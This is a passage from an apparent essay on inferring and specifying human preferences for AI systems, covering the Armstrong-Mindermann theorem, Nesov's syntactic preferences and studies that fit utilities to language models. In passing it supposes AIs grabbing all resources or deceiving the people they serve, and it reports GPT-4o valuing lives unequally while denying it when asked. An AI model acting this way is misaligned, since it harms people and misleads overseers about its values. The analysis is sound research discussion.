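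When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favors the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. In the simplest explanation of the woman's behavior, running the planner on the reward function gives her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three degenerate explanations above. If those lines take 200 bits, each degenerate explanation is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest one. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner also turns any sensible account of her into its opposite, which is about the same length.

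They then argue, without a proof, that a sensible account is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to include the size of each of her biases, and a bias can vary from one good to another. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would need a figure for each. The account also depends on who is judging her. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when an experimenter argued for one of the answers.

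This unproved step matters because explanations of about the same length can still differ greatly in probability. With weights like AIXI's, an explanation 20 bits shorter than its opposite would start out about a million times more probable. But which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible account is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that defining one is a long-standing open problem. If they are right that the sensible account is much longer, the razor overwhelmingly favours the degenerate explanations.

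Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. A penalty for long running times leaves the indifferent explanation nearly as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similar in complexity excludes all three explanations in the table, but it should still allow combinations of them, such as using the indifferent explanation in some states and the rational one in the rest.

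### What an observer has to assume

People often agree in their judgments of one another's goals and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a machine that infers preferences will need them too.

The most common model of choice in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she chooses the best option more reliably. Suppose the woman takes the diamond 88% of the time. The diamond must be worth 1 more to her than the glass if β = 2, but 1 less if β = −2. Researchers who assume β is positive rule out the anti-rational explanation, that she tends to choose the option she values less.

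That is a sensible assumption, but the rule also treats errors as random, while people err systematically. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a designer who adds a list of known biases may miss important ones, and that Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to a machine that tries to learn biases and preferences together. It also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, in which case there may be no finished preference to find. Nesov could accept this, since this construction could be part of the reflection that defines a preference on his account. He would then need a description of how she constructs preferences, which her past choices don't supply.

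Looking inside the person can help, as Nesov suspected. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if he has two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She may call because she wants money and thinks, from the cards, that she will probably win, or because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and thinks, from his manner, that he probably will. If Alice is a program, its code can show which motive it has. It wants money if it estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above ½, and it wants to seduce Bob if it estimates the chance from his behavior and calls when it is below ½.

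But this works only if variables with names like "cards" and "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean. Without the names, each program compares a number with ½, and the reader has to work out what the number represents. A human brain has no such labels, so the designer must connect its symbols to cards, money and Bob, which is the kind of connection Nesov had hoped to avoid.

### Inferring goals when the ontologies already match

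Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, examined how a machine might infer a person's ontology and utility function together from what the person sees and does. Existing methods assumed that the person plans with the machine's ontology. If someone gets a calculation wrong because they don't know about quantum physics, a machine using such a method has to conclude either that they wanted the result of the wrong calculation or that they made an error. To explain the error properly, the machine's model of their mistakes would have to include their ontology anyway.

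The goals a machine infers also depend on how it models the link between goals and behavior. If a woman spends an afternoon filling in a job application, the machine will tend to infer that she wants a job if it models people as working through subgoals, and that she wants a completed form if it models them as pursuing their goals directly.

Taylor considered three ways for the machine to plan once it had a model of the person. It could imitate her. It could search for plans that look good according to her own model of the world, which would let it solve a puzzle whose answer she could check but not find. Or it could translate her utilities into its own ontology, as de Blanc proposed, and use its own better predictions. Translation would make the most of the machine's abilities, but Taylor was pessimistic about it because it would need a very powerful and reliable mapping between ontologies.

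Christiano replied that he saw no credible strategy for inferring a person's goals, even without a mismatch of ontologies. He called the problem "probably just ill-posed/incoherent" and wanted to avoid any approach that depended on solving it. The alternatives he knew of defined everything in terms of human behaviour, and would avoid the ontology problem too. Taylor mostly agreed that a method able to recognise human error under a shared ontology could also handle errors that come from differing ontologies. But she thought easier versions of the ontology problem were still worth solving, because they could help with concrete physical tasks. She thought a few researchers might produce useful models of something like diamond maximisation within a few years, and she believed Christiano doubted this. She became more interested in machines that search for plans the person would judge to be good,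 with some adjustment for the machine's better predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports Christiano's diagnosis. Their observer knows the person's environment perfectly and describes it with the same states and actions as she does, but still can't determine her goals. But a machine that works from what people would do, as Christiano suggests, also incorporates their mistakes. He noted that both imitation and planning with the person's own model work well only if she can come to model the world as well as the machine does.

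### Describing values and being able to specify them

Even a correct account of someone's values might not show how to build a machine that has them. In *Descriptive vs. specifiable values*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), distinguishes helping an agent pursue its values from *specifying* values. Someone who only wants to help needs only a description of the agent's behavior as an imperfect attempt to push the world in certain directions. Specifying values requires knowing what made the agent have these values rather than others, whether it will keep them, and what change to its workings or origins would give it different ones.

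The two programs for "Regulate" differ in this way. An observer can describe both as preferring a comfortable room. In the program that stores the room model and the utilities, changing the score of a stifling room from ½ to 0.8 makes the heater stay on after "warm". The one-line program has no such number, so an engineer would have to rewrite the rule. Benson-Tilsen thinks people are more like the one-line program, in that they have no clear component that contains their values. He adds that even a separate utility function presupposes a settled understanding of what is possible in the world, and that gaining it may change an agent's values. A designer who follows Nesov therefore needs both a description of the person's preference and a way to specify the machine's.

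### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can repeat a question many times, change a single word, and inspect the model's internals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

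They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to every outcome, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices, the more coherent the preferences.

A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

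The most widely noticed results were exchange rates between lives. For each group of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* lives saved. If two groups have *a* = 1 but their values of *b* differ by 2.3, one life in the favoured group is worth ten in the other. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

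### How far the answers survive rewording

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages. They also reworded the questions, added typing errors, altered the punctuation, replaced the labels A and B, and placed the questions after long passages of unrelated software engineering text. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with one another, far more than randomly generated rankings did. This is good evidence that the rankings did not depend on one particular prompt, though it comes from two closely related models.

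A preference ranking can stay much the same overall while particular trade-offs change. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for features such as a better view or a higher floor, and compares the estimates across three paraphrases. In one run, GPT-4o's estimated value for a higher floor was close to zero. Llama's estimates were the least robust. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes coherence about economic content, such as risk and return, from invariance to features that should make no difference. The models it tested rarely produced cyclic preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines whether survey results about models' cultural values reflect the models or the design of the evaluation, and finds significant limitations in the survey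 method.

Asking each question in both orders can correct for a model's habit of favouring one answer position, but it can also make that habit look like indifference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare this to marking a student who always ticks the first box. If the examiner reverses the options on half the papers, the student scores exactly 50%, which the examiner may mistake for balanced judgment. The researchers put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 40 times each. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders on all 18, so it scored 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no leaning) to 1 (complete commitment). When allowed to reason, it stuck to a letter on only 22% of the dilemmas, and its score rose to 0.63. Apparent indifference in this kind of experiment may therefore have nothing to do with the options. A strong preference is more reliable evidence,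 because a model that always answers "B" can't produce one.

A model may not even have a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four domains. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If it has a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and the order stayed fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

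Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so it can break the 70% rule even with a single ranking. This test therefore doesn't refute them outright. But the formula can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because it always favours the outcome with the higher mean.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings, perhaps inherited from the many people who wrote its training data. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, DeepSeek-R1 14B about 4.9, and a crowd of human respondents about 2.6. The method is less reliable at around five rankings, and it also found about 4.9 in OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people. City populations don't depend on anyone's values, so at least some of these rankings must reflect confusion about facts, which the observer again has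 to separate from preferences.

### From choices to conduct

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether elicited preferences affect anything else a model does. They first repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

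The models could have done better work, since judges preferred what they wrote 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. The models also took account of what the sponsor would fund, since harmful causes made their work worse. The result therefore counts strongly against treating the fitted utilities as general motives, although a motive might also show in behavior other than the quality of an essay.

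Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tied choices to action more directly by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The researchers found stable preferences, including one for leisure and one for well-written prompts. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. The two studies don't conflict, because picking certain tasks and working harder for certain rewards are different dispositions.

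The gap between choices and conduct also matters for attempts to change a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to answer their questions as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and its political bias decreased even in new scenarios. This training specifies which of two outcomes the model will choose, but Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that we can't assume it also specifies what the model will do in other situations.

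### Described outcomes and epistemic states

Most of these experiments measure semantic preferences over outcomes described in words, rather than verdicts about what to do in each epistemic state. A score for "You receive a diamond" depends on what counts as a diamond, so the chemist's question about carbon-14 applies here too. The score also doesn't determine what to do when a laboratory report casts doubt on whether a particular stone is a diamond.

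Rewording a question or adding pages of software engineering text slightly changes the model's epistemic state. But these changes are irrelevant, and the right response is to give the same answer, so these checks don't show how a preference responds to a discovery. Wang and colleagues ask the model for a decision and make it binding, but the decision is only about which task to do next.

One of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They asked models to evaluate uncertain events, such as a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028, without giving any probabilities. In the larger models, the utility of such an event was roughly the average utility of the specific ways it could happen, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. These utilities depend on the model's beliefs, so new evidence about the candidates ought to change them in a predictable way. But the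 experimenters chose the events and their wording in advance, so the experiment doesn't test how a model would respond to a discovery that required new words.

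## Whether preferences defined this way protect what people care about in the world

Suppose a designer overcomes these obstacles and builds a machine that shares Ann's syntactic preference, in Nesov's sense. Ann cares about her children, her town and the novel she is writing, and none of these appears in the definition. Nesov told Wei Dai in April 2010 that this makes no difference, provided somebody can represent her preference in terms of inputs and outputs. The machine would prefer the actions Ann would want to perform, but "the outcome is exactly the same" as if it preferred what she wants for the world.

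Preferences defined this way protect what Ann cares about if the machine is exactly where she is, with her eyes and hands, because the same actions in the same place have the same effects. This is less obvious when the machine's computer breaks, its surroundings are not what they seem, or it has a different body and self from Ann's.

### Faulty hardware

A program, considered as a mathematical object, cannot overheat, and its code does not specify what happens if the chip running it melts. An agent that ontological boxing defines as such an object might therefore have no reason to look after its computer. According to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an agent that does not model itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* pointed out that AIXI, an extreme case, considers only computable models of the world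 but is itself uncomputable, so it can't find itself in any of them. Computable versions do little better, because they would have to be exponentially larger than they are to model themselves decently.

Nesov had reached his answer only a few days before Wei Dai raised the subject. He said that human preferences are largely about causes and effects, so an agent that has them will think about anything that affects what it can do later, including its computer. The agent will value the computer because it is useful, so nobody has to define it as the agent's own hardware.

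World programs show how this could work. Suppose the thermostat's chip sits next to the heater, and three "on" commands in a row melt it and leave the heater on permanently. A world program can represent this by running the thermostat until it has output "on" three times in a row, then ignoring its output. A strategy that pauses after two "on" commands keeps the room from becoming permanently stifling. A preference that ranks this strategy above those that melt the chip protects the chip, even though the ranking refers only to readings and switch positions.

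The program with the preference has to take precautions before the chip melts, because afterwards it is no longer running. Some faults are harder to notice. If a stray particle changes a stored "warm" to "cold", the thermostat is in an ordinary epistemic state for which "on" is the right verdict, and it overheats the room. A machine with preferences about consequences could store each reading three times and use the majority value. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Some risk remains, but human engineers can't reduce such risks to zero either.

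The same answer is less convincing for harm done inside the computer, such as simulated torture, which Nesov thought the answer would also prevent. One machine might work out its actions by simulating suffering people in detail, and another might look up the same actions in a table. Both follow the same strategy. An ordering of strategies leaves out, by design, how an agent computes them, so it can't rank the second machine above the first. The original agreement criterion can, because it covers what an agent should think as well as what it should do.

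In the comments on *Why you must maximize expected utility*, the post's author described how easily a theorist could overlook this distinction. Forbidding ultimate preferences about which algorithm a machine runs might simplify proofs about self-modifying AI, but the author thought it would clearly be wrong. Nesov's answer therefore works for damage the agent can foresee, but it covers harmful computation only if the preference also applies to thoughts or if choices about what to compute count as outputs.

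### One epistemic state in two worlds

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a compound he abbreviated as XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes the same as water, quenches thirst equally well and is indistinguishable from it at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could analyse the liquids, Oscar₁ on Earth and his counterpart Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam argued that "water" still refers to H₂O when Oscar₁ uses it and to XYZ when Oscar₂ does. *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the argument from the meanings of words to the contents of attitudes such as beliefs. If they are right, the two Oscars also want different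 liquids.

The agreement criterion can't capture this difference. The Oscars have exactly the same information to reason from, and reflection would lead them to the same verdicts. They therefore have the same preference on Nesov's definition, so the definition seems to leave out what their desires are about.

Putnam's explanation of how "water" gets its reference makes the omission less serious. A speaker points to some liquid and calls it water, and anything else is water if it is the same liquid as most of what people around him call water. Scientists may need a long time to find out what counts as the same liquid, and they can correct earlier answers. If the glass he pointed to turns out to contain gin, he withdraws the definition. Both Oscars follow this rule, but their word refers to different liquids because they live beside different lakes.

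Suppose each Oscar gives his preference to a machine on his own planet. The verdict "fill the barrel from the lake" gets each of them the liquid he wants. If a merchant secretly fills the barrel on Earth with XYZ, Oscar₁'s machine will accept it, as he would, because neither has evidence of the switch. If a chemist later shows that the barrel and the lake contain different liquids, the verdict "keep only what matches the lake" will lead the machine to reject the XYZ. On Twin Earth, the same verdict would lead the other machine to reject H₂O, so one set of verdicts can be right on both planets.

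A preference defined this way can still go wrong if the machine is in the wrong place. A machine on Twin Earth with Oscar₁'s preference and memories would match its barrel to the local lake and ship him XYZ. The preference protects what he wants only if the machine has the same connection to his surroundings as he does, or learns that it has been moved.

David Lewis, whose answer to Putnam's permutation argument relied on eligible referents, took a different approach to the contents of the mind. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) allowed that the meanings of words may depend on more than what is in the speaker's head. But he thought we assign objects to beliefs and desires mainly to describe states of the head by their causes and effects. In an example he took from John Perry, a madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume, and Heimson's head might match Hume's in every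 way relevant to this belief. Lewis concluded that they believe the same thing, although only Hume is right.

On this view, the Oscars want the same thing in the sense that explains their behaviour, and the agreement criterion captures that sense. This is a good defence of the criterion as an account of what motivates an agent. But a designer who has to deliver the right liquid also needs to know which lake the agent is standing beside.

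In the second example, *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone could float in a tank for life with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with reality. In 1989 he added that few parents would wish their children a happy life based on deceptions the children would never detect.

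Ann's syntactic preference can reflect this. If she scored only how each moment feels, she would accept a place in the tank. But she ranks strategies, which include how she responds to the offer, and she can rank refusing above accepting even if accepting would lead to a lifetime of more pleasant inputs. So a preference defined without reference to the outside world need not be a preference for pleasant experiences.

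Someone who has entered the tank won't remember doing so, and her epistemic state could be the same as that of a novelist at a real desk. The best verdict for both may then be "finish the chapter", though only the one at the real desk will produce a book. Nozick set this problem aside because whether life in the machine would be good is a different question from whether anyone can know she is not already in it. A utility function defined over real novels would not help the woman in the tank either, because she would still have to apply it using false beliefs.

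"Right in both worlds" can therefore mean only that a choice is the best bet given the evidence. Suppose Ann values finishing a real novel at 10, an ordinary year at 5, and wrongly believing that she has finished a novel at 0. A publisher offers her a year's retreat that would let her finish, but with probability *p* the retreat is secretly an experience machine. Accepting has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *p*), so she should go if *p* is below ½. If *p* is 0.1, the expected value is 9 and accepting is the right choice, even though she has a one in ten chance of ending up in the machine.

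A machine that managed the retreat and knew about the tank would be in a different epistemic state, so its best bet would be different. Nesov's claim holds if it means that the machine makes the best use of its evidence. But the machine will protect Ann only if its preferences concern whether she is deceived, and not just whether the machine itself is deceived.

### Values about oneself

Ann's wish to stay out of the tank is about herself. A machine with the same wish about itself would stay out of the tank but might be willing to put Ann in it.

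A commenter on *Why you must maximize expected utility* described a version of this problem in which two AIs run identical algorithms and each tries to monopolise all the planet's resources. They satisfy the agreement criterion, because in any epistemic state both would recommend that the agent in that state take as much as it can. But any resources one AI takes are unavailable to the other. If they are in the same state, they might still cooperate, since each can infer that the other will do the same as it does. They lose that reason to cooperate when their observations differ, for example when one of them finds itself next to the only power station.

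The participant thought the two AIs were, in a reasonable sense, steering the future in the same direction. The post's author disagreed, and suggested that two agents share a direction only if they get the same payoff whatever each of them does. If there are ten units of resources and the first AI takes them all, the payoffs are 10 and 0, so the AIs fail this test. In the author's view, a rule such as "make paperclips if you are Alice's AI and staples if you are Carol's" is a function that gives each agent a different direction, rather than a direction itself.

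Lewis provided a way to describe the difference. Philosophers commonly treat the object of a belief or desire as a proposition, which he understood as a set of possible worlds. He proposed using a property instead, which he understood as a set of possible individuals. Every proposition has a matching property. Wanting there to be no poverty is the same as wanting to have the property of living in a world without poverty, which everyone in such a world has. Wanting to be rich is different, because some people in a world are rich and others are not, so no set of worlds can capture it.

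His main example is a pair of gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but not a new fact about the world. Desires work the same way. Both gods want exactly the world they have. If one also came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but he would not want any further proposition to be true.

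The two AIs want the same property, owning everything, but they can't both have it. The agreement criterion treats the AIs as alike because it compares properties. The obvious fix is to turn the property into a proposition. Instead of giving the machine Ann's wish to be rich, the designer gives it the wish that *Ann* be rich.

The repair would also help with another of Nozick's devices, the result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He found such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. A machine that copied Ann's wish to write a novel would write one itself. With the translated wish, its goal would be for Ann to write the novel, and it might help by handling her mail while she works.

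But a ranking of strategies contains no symbol for "me" that a designer could replace. It represents Ann's tendency to eat when she is hungry only as signals coming in from her stomach and commands going out to her hands and jaw. To translate this, the designer has to work out that the food is for Ann, so that the "me" who should eat becomes Ann and the "me" who should act becomes the machine, which might cook her dinner. This requires judging what the signals mean, so the designer has to restore some of the semantics that Nesov had removed.

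The machine also has to identify Ann. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai listed three ways to build a selfish agent.

- Its utility function depends on its own perceptions, as AIXI's does.
- Its utility function is about the world and includes a detailed, permanent description of the agent.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

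People are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so the second design doesn't fit them. A designer could, however, give a machine a description of Ann. One commenter compared the human "me" to a number stored on a computer that gives the position of some data in a file. The number still works if someone moves the whole computer, but it points to different data if they copy only the number to another computer. Ann's "me" refers to her because it is in her, and extracting her preference is like copying only the number. Commenters also argued that another agent could care about one particular person, and that a record of that person's past brain state would be enough to identify them. Designers who had extracted Ann's preference would probably have such a record.

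A record no longer identifies a single person once that person has been copied. Suppose an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, she regards both copies as her future self, so the first option is worth an average of ½ and the second an average of 1. She therefore wants the copy to choose the second option, but if it is still an egoist, it will choose the first. Wei Dai concluded that she would want to turn herself into some other kind of agent before the copying. He also suggested that a person might come to see the narrowing of her concern as a mistake and undo it. Undoing all of it would leave her with no selfish values to translate. He did not know whether people should freeze their selfish values or undo them, so a designer can't count on reflection to remove the problem.

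The word "us" raises a similar problem. *De Dicto and De Se Reference Matters for Alignment* considers three ways a machine might interpret how much people care about human suffering. First, people may care about humans in particular, and a machine that adopted this value would also care about humans. Second, they may care about whatever meets some standard they use to justify their concern, and the machine might decide that machines meet it better. Third, they may care about their own kind, and a machine that adopted this value would care about machines. The post argues that the third interpretation is the most likely, because evolution would have produced that kind of concern, and because under the first it would be a coincidence that the species humans care about is their own.

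The post expresses doubt that replacing "us" with "humans" would preserve the values. People's reasons for caring about one another, such as their dependence on each other, also contain "us". A machine that cared about humans without such reasons might hold its values rigidly, as a fanatic does. The post leaves open whether a network of values could function the same way after the replacement.

*On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* introduced the argument on another forum. A reader there replied that this is not a problem for a machine that learns by watching what a particular human tries to get. Such a machine can learn that the human wants a cookie without wanting one itself. The reader granted that there might be a problem for more abstract plans to learn human values and then want the same things, and Nesov's proposal is a plan of that kind. The author answered that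 "human wants cookie" is too little understanding to act on, because the machine also needs to know what the human really wants and under what conditions. Without that knowledge, the machine would pursue cookies as single-mindedly as a paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips.

The agreement criterion works unchanged for impartial wishes, such as the wish that nobody be poor, because the machine's goal is the same world that Ann wants. Her other wishes depend on "me" and "us", which a designer has to translate. This is much less work than translating everything in her model of the world, and the designer would not usually have to redo it after new discoveries in physics.

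### States no human could occupy

So far, the machine has had roughly the same senses and abilities as Ann. A real machine might have infrared cameras, a thousand arms and a perfect memory, and would spend most of its time in epistemic states that no human has ever been in.

Suppose an engineer replaces the thermostat with a device whose sensor has three readings, "cold", "mild" and "hot", and which controls a window as well as a heater. The new device can take four actions after each reading, so it has 4³ = 64 possible strategies. The old ranking of four strategies includes none of them. A syntactic preference can therefore lose its domain too, when the equipment changes rather than the physics. De Blanc's method doesn't help, because it assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same.

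Even replacing a sensor can reverse a rule's effect. If the old sensor sent 1 for "cold" and 0 for "warm", and the new one sends the opposite, a copy of the old rule will heat warm rooms and leave cold ones unheated. This turns "Regulate" into "Reverse", the worst of the four strategies. To prevent this, the engineer has to know that both signals represent room temperature. She is then using knowledge of the world to translate the rule, which Nesov's proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

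Nesov's best reply is that Ann's preference already covers what to do when she learns of new means and new bodies. People learn to read thermometers, drive excavators and use artificial hands by reading the manual and trying the controls, without anyone having to translate their values first. Nesov makes the same assumption in his thought experiment about the AI that leaves a sealed simulation, since the discoveries he had in mind included "new ways of being implemented" outside.

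A designer could start with a machine that has the same kind of inputs and outputs as Ann. This might be an emulation of Ann in a simulated office with a screen and a keyboard. The screen would show data from the infrared cameras, and typed commands would move the thousand arms. The arms' actions would then follow from one of the strategies that Ann's preference ranks. If the emulated Ann thought a direct connection would work better, she could have one built, test it against the screen, and switch over when she trusted it. Somebody still has to translate between the hardware and Ann's inputs and outputs, but they can do it when there is evidence to check the translation against, and the designer doesn't have to foresee every sensor.

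The screen is a weak point, because something has to decide what appears on it. A report that omitted a distant massacre would leave Ann in a state where "continue" was the right verdict, and the killing would go on. Christiano and colleagues' problem of training an honest reporter also arises here. The emulated Ann could insist on spot checks and rival reports, but she could only request checks she had thought of.

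Human memory and lifespan are also limits. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years. A strategy is defined for longer histories, but no human could live through them, so there is no ordinary fact about what Ann would want after reading a trillion words. The designer could imagine Ann with a larger memory, a longer life or a staff of researchers, but these versions of Ann might disagree.

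The reply also depends on how much a human mind can learn. People can judge what a dog should do, but a dog's preferences give very little guidance on what a person should do in a chemistry laboratory, because no series of sights and smells will teach a dog chemistry. Language lets people learn far more than dogs can, but some of a machine's concepts may still be beyond them.

Ann could respond by enlarging her own mind in steps, approving each step before taking it. Her preference covers the first step, since she can understand and judge the proposal. Each enlarged Ann would then judge the next step. But two different series of steps, both approved this way, could lead to minds that disagree.

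The agreement criterion is therefore most secure in states that Ann could reach by learning. Beyond those states, her authority can pass to successors she has approved, though the criterion may not pick out a single successor. If a machine starts with senses and concepts unlike hers, its designers need a translation before they can apply her verdicts.
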